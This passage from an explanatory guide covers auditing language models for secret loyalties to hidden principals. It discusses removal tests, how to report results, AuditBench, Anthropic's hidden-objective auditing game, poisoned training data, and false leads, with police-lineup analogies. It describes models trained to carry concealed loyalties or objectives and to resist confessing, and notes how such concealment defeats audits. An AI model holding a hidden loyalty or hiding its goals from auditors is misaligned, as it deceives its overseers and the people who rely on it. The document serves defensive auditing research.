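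The differences between training methods are large and hard to predict. The methods' ranking changed from quirk to quirk and sometimes between the two families of base models. Mixing in unrelated material, a common way to make a test more realistic, made the quirk clearly harder for the oracle to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two and about the same in four. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, which suggests the differences between methods are not just noise.

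In a removal test, a threshold set on easy models may therefore be much too high for hard ones. The procedure would then miss more principals, but its false naming rate might look excellent because no candidate scores high enough to be named.

The study is a limited guide to loyalty audits because its models had about a billion parameters, none of their quirks was a loyalty, and all four methods relied on activations. The models showed their quirks about equally often, so a purely behavioural test that used the right trigger should have scored them about equally too. The warning is therefore strongest for audits that rely on activations.

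Concealment can also hinder behavioural audits. In *AuditBench*, the agent's average success rate was 51.3% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing, but 22.2% on models that had learned from demonstrations and had stronger training against it. On the harder group, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 extra tools than with ordinary conversation alone. Sheshadri and colleagues did not match how strongly the models showed their behaviours, so part of the gap between the groups may reflect that difference rather than concealment.

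Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing on models made by several methods, including distillation, and reporting how often each model shows its behaviour. In a removal test, the auditor can go further and keep one training method out of the tuning group. If a threshold set on models trained from demonstrations still works on distilled ones, the auditor has some reason to expect it to work on a loyalty installed by an unknown method. If it fails, the auditor finds out before accusing anyone.

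Removing a known principal also doesn't fully reproduce the case where nobody thought to list the principal. The list still contains many plausible substitutes after Norrvik is deleted, perhaps because the people who drew it up were thinking about Norrvik when they included its rivals and partners. A principal that nobody thought of may have no close neighbours on the list, in which case the removal test would overstate the risk of a false naming. It may also have a close neighbour by accident, with no matched controls to show that the neighbour's score is ordinary.

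A more realistic test could have one team train the models and a second team draw up the candidate list without knowing the principals. Whenever the second team leaves out a true principal, the auditor gets an unplanned absent-principal case. The share of true principals that the second team lists roughly measures the list's coverage, provided the first team chose principals roughly as an attacker would.

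## Reporting the result and searching beyond the list

If an auditor publishes only a company's name, readers can't tell whether the list had five candidates or 500, or whether a control scored almost as high. The report should let them check how the auditor reached the decision.

| The report gives | So that readers can check |
|---|---|
| Every version of the candidate list, with dates | Whether the auditor added a name after seeing its score |
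| The scenarios and activation conditions | Which loyalties the test could not have triggered |
| All scores, including those of controls and the reference model | Whether the top score is unusual |
| The threshold and the date the auditor fixed it | Whether the auditor chose it to fit the result |
| The removal test's results, as counts | How often the procedure names a wrong party |
| How often the procedure names a listed principal | How much it means when the procedure names no one |
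| The estimated coverage and its basis | How likely the principal is to be off the list |

Police lineups show why the other outcomes matter. APS describes 6,734 real lineups. If police had recorded only those in which the witness picked the suspect, they would have lost nearly 4,000 results, including about 1,600 in which the witness picked a filler. The filler picks were the only known errors, so the files would have contained none.

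A rejection can also be evidence. APS's *One and Done* describes a witness who rejected a lineup but was certain by the trial that a man named Flores was the accomplice she had seen. Her testimony helped convict him. John Wixted argues that her rejection and her first description of the accomplice point towards Flores's innocence. Similarly, an auditor who finds nothing against Norrvik in March but names it as the principal in June should report both results.

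### Wording the three results

These examples use the invented error rates from earlier sections, with a 10% chance before the audit that the model has any secret loyalty. Scores are in standard deviations above the average control. When a candidate passes the threshold, the auditor could write:

> Norrvik scored 3.9, above the threshold of 3.3. In tests on 60 models whose principals were not on the list, the same procedure named a wrong party 12 times. If this model has a secret loyalty, there is an estimated 60% chance that its principal is on the list. On these figures, when the procedure names a candidate, it is right about 39% of the time. This justifies checking Norrvik's contacts with the developer, but not publicly accusing Norrvik.

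When no candidate passes:

> No candidate reached the threshold of 3.3. The procedure also named no one for 21 of 60 test models whose principals were on the list. If this model has a secret loyalty, there is an estimated 40% chance that its principal is missing from the list. The result lowers the estimated probability of a secret loyalty from 10% to about 6%, but does not rule one out.

The second summary leaves out the highest-scoring candidate's name because readers could take it as an accusation, but the name should still appear in the full table of scores.

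Sometimes several similar candidates pass and the auditor can't separate them:

> The model favoured four manufacturers that sell cranes to small ports. None of the 20 controls, which sell mainly to large ports, reached the threshold. The four scores are too close to separate, so the evidence does not identify an individual company. The principal may be one of these firms, an organisation they belong to or a similar firm that is not on the list.

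Calling the model loyal to all small-port manufacturers would go too far. Lamerton and Roger describe one of their models as loyal to a category, politicians who resemble its principal, but they had trained it to serve only one politician. The category must also be specific enough to test. The audits in *Distill to Detect* (2026) counted naming a concrete preference, such as one for Fanta, as a success and "the model seems biased" as a failure.

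### What "no candidate named" can mean

When an audit names no one, the model may have no secret loyalty, its principal may be missing from the list, or the test may have been too weak to trigger the behaviour. In the earlier example of 1,000 audits, the model had no loyalty in 855 of the 908 that named no one. If investigators already know that a loyalty exists, an unlisted principal is the most likely explanation, with a probability of about 60%.

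A test can be too weak even when researchers know what they are looking for. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of 13 AuditBench models against criteria set in advance. To pass, a model had to show its hidden behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it. The 95% interval for how much more often it did so than the untrained model also had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. Only seven models passed. Sheshadri and colleagues, who made the models, had found that the models did show their hidden behaviours, so the different result may be due to the prompts or the stricter standard.

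Further checks can help to separate the three explanations.

| Check | If there is no loyalty | If the principal is unlisted | If the test was too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same test on a model trained to favour a listed firm | Finds the loyalty | Finds the loyalty | Misses the loyalty |
| Same candidates in new situations | No one stands out | No one stands out | A listed candidate stands out |
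| Search of the training data | Nothing suspicious | Examples that favour someone else | Examples that favour a listed candidate |
| Search of the model without a list | Only leads that a clean model also gives | A new name that passes a fresh test | A listed name that passes a fresh test |

The auditor should start with the first check, using a planted loyalty about as narrow as the one they fear. A test that catches a model favouring a firm in every tender might miss one that does so only for large contracts. If every check finds nothing, the auditor can rule out only the kinds of loyalty these checks would have found.

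### Searching without a name

Lamerton and Roger measured how much auditors depend on knowing the principal. They gave auditors five levels of knowledge. At each level, they used five techniques to collect 150 responses from each of seven loyal models. People then checked every response that the judge model had flagged.

| What the auditor knew | Detection rate per model | Highest rate for one technique on one model |
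|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| Also what activates this loyalty | 0% | 0% |
| The principal, but not what activates the loyalty | 0–6% | 17% |
| Both | 1–17% | 33% |

Knowing what activates the loyalty didn't help without the politician's name. The Petri auditing tool did no better, because its conversations at the first three levels never triggered the loyalty. The scoring was strict, though. The judge's instructions required a response to reveal the politician, the activation condition and the behaviour, so a partial clue received no credit even if it might have given a human auditor a lead.

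Reading the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, 100 random conversations from each of three training sets and asked it to rate how concerning each was, from 1 to 5. The prompt did not mention loyalty or any politician.

| Poisoned share of the training set | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned conversations among these | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
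| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) | 36–92% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) | 23–88% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) | 6–79% |

The counts are very small, but even one in three is about ten times the poisoned share of that training set. An auditor can read the flagged conversations to see who benefits when the model complies. Going by names alone could mislead the auditor, because the training data also included refusals to act for other politicians.

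This monitor would probably miss the loyalty to Norrvik. The conversations that taught the loyalty to a politician encouraged extreme acts such as violence, which stand out far more than a slanted comparison of crane warranties. Training data can also pass on a behaviour without showing it. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained new models on the answers that 14 AuditBench models gave to ordinary questions. The new models learned about the hidden behaviours and often admitted to them. Removing every answer that visibly showed the behaviour did not significantly change how often the new models admitted to it.

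### What different kinds of access revealed

In an auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025, the three teams with access to training data succeeded and the team without it failed. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues) describes the model, whose hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Developers use reward models, which are trained to imitate human ratings, to score answers during training. The organisers invented 52 flaws in reward models and taught the model about them through fake documents, which were about one in 10,000 of the documents in the main collection the teams could search.

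| Team | Access | Found the objective? | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | The same, but no sparse autoencoders | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | No | More than 70 |

A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into features that people can interpret. A researcher on team 1 entered a sentence about an AI model with concerning behaviours, noticed an active feature related to flaws in reward models and followed it to the documents. Team 3 gave the model the opening words of supposedly private notes and noticed that its output kept mentioning reward models. The team was about to search the data for that term when a recurring fictional name led it to the documents by accident. Team 4 could in principle have succeeded through conversation, because the model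 would describe the flaws when asked about the invented study that reported them, but the team never learned of the study.

Only four teams took part, and they differed in size. The search was unusually easy because the documents stated the key facts outright. All four teams audited the same model, so the game doesn't show how often such a search would report a hidden objective in a model that has none.

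AuditBench provides many more trials. Its AI agent had ordinary chat access to the 56 models, usually with one extra tool, and made its ten guesses without a list of candidates.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Batches of answers with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
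| Batches of user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Batches of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools used a second model to write up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

The averages include behaviours that appear in almost every conversation. The loyalty to Russia's interests is harder to find because ordinary prompting often failed to bring it out, and Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the agent can't identify something it never observes.

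In another AuditBench example, a search produced the principal's name. The model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. When the agent had the model write user messages, the users in them said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated researchers from different companies and found the favouritism. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Lamerton and Roger used a similar technique and found nothing until they knew the principal, so the technique will not expose every loyalty.

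### False leads

Searching without a list can also lead to reports of a hidden goal that doesn't exist. Prasanna and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to read 50 answers from a model with no planted behaviour and either describe its hidden behaviour or conclude that it had none. Claude correctly found none in 53% of trials when the model had received a neutral prompt, but in only 8% when the prompt had told the model not to deny having a goal.

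With the second prompt, a report of "some hidden goal" is almost no evidence that the model has one. Even if the auditor reported a hidden goal for every model that had one, it would also report one for about 92% of clean models, so the report would barely change the odds. The invented goals were usually vague, such as keeping users engaged. A report that names Norrvik is more informative, provided that auditing a clean reference model doesn't produce the same name.

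Prasanna and colleagues also found that models trained on the AuditBench models' answers were easier to audit than the originals. From three answers, the auditor identified at least the topic of the hidden behaviour in 78% of trials, compared with 38% for the originals. It often missed exactly how the behaviour worked, so this kind of search may give better evidence for a category of principal than for an individual. The result also somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the researchers used their knowledge of the true behaviour to choose which saved version of each new model to audit.

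An auditor with access to activations can look for differences from a clean reference model. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) needs only that reference model and ordinary text, and it indicates what the unusual computation is broadly about. But *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that loyalty to an entity may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge of it, and that narrow loyalties may leave a fainter trace.

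### Testing a lead

A search can also turn up a name by chance. Suppose a clean model compares bids from 200 manufacturers, 20 times each, and is equally likely to favour or reject each bid. There is a 69% chance that at least one manufacturer will win 16 or more of its 20 comparisons. In 100 new comparisons, that manufacturer should win about 50, whereas one that the model favours 65% of the time should win about 65.

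The auditor can therefore treat the name as a new hypothesis and test it from the beginning:

1. Record the name, its source and the date.
2. Put it on a new version of the list, with fresh controls that the same search could easily have turned up.
3. Write new scenarios, including the kind of situation in which the lead appeared.
4. Run them on the reference model too, and give the transcripts to judges who have not seen the earlier ones.
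5. Apply a threshold set in advance, and report this round alongside all the earlier ones.

Each round adds another chance of falsely naming a candidate, just as each extra candidate does. If that chance is 1% per round, the total over five independent rounds is just under 5%.

### Testing the same witness twice

Police sometimes hold a second lineup to confirm an identification, and the suspect is often the only person who appears in both, as Ronald Cotton was. *The effects of repeated lineups and delay on eyewitness identification* (Lin, Strube and Roediger, 2019) cites a study in which 88% of people who identified a suspect in a showup picked him again in a later lineup, whether or not they had been right. *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once* (Wixted, Wells and colleagues, 2021) explains that a test strengthens the memory signal from the suspect's face, even if he is innocent.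 It recommends against testing the same witness on the same suspect more than once, including in the courtroom.

Repeating the fillers as well as the suspect doesn't solve the problem. Lin and colleagues showed 1,474 people the same six faces twice, one to five days apart. The share who chose someone rose from 59% to 71% in one experiment and from 67% to 79% in the other, but correct identifications did not increase. About two-thirds of those who chose someone from a lineup without the culprit picked the same person again. Highly confident choices remained accurate in both lineups.

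A human auditor remembers the first audit even if the model starts the second one afresh. An auditor who suspected Brackwell in the first round may suspect it again in the second because the name is familiar, or because they do not want to contradict themselves. Using new judges and hiding the company names can keep this bias out of the scoring. It could still affect the choice of scenarios, so the person who writes them should know what kind of situation to test but not which company is suspected.
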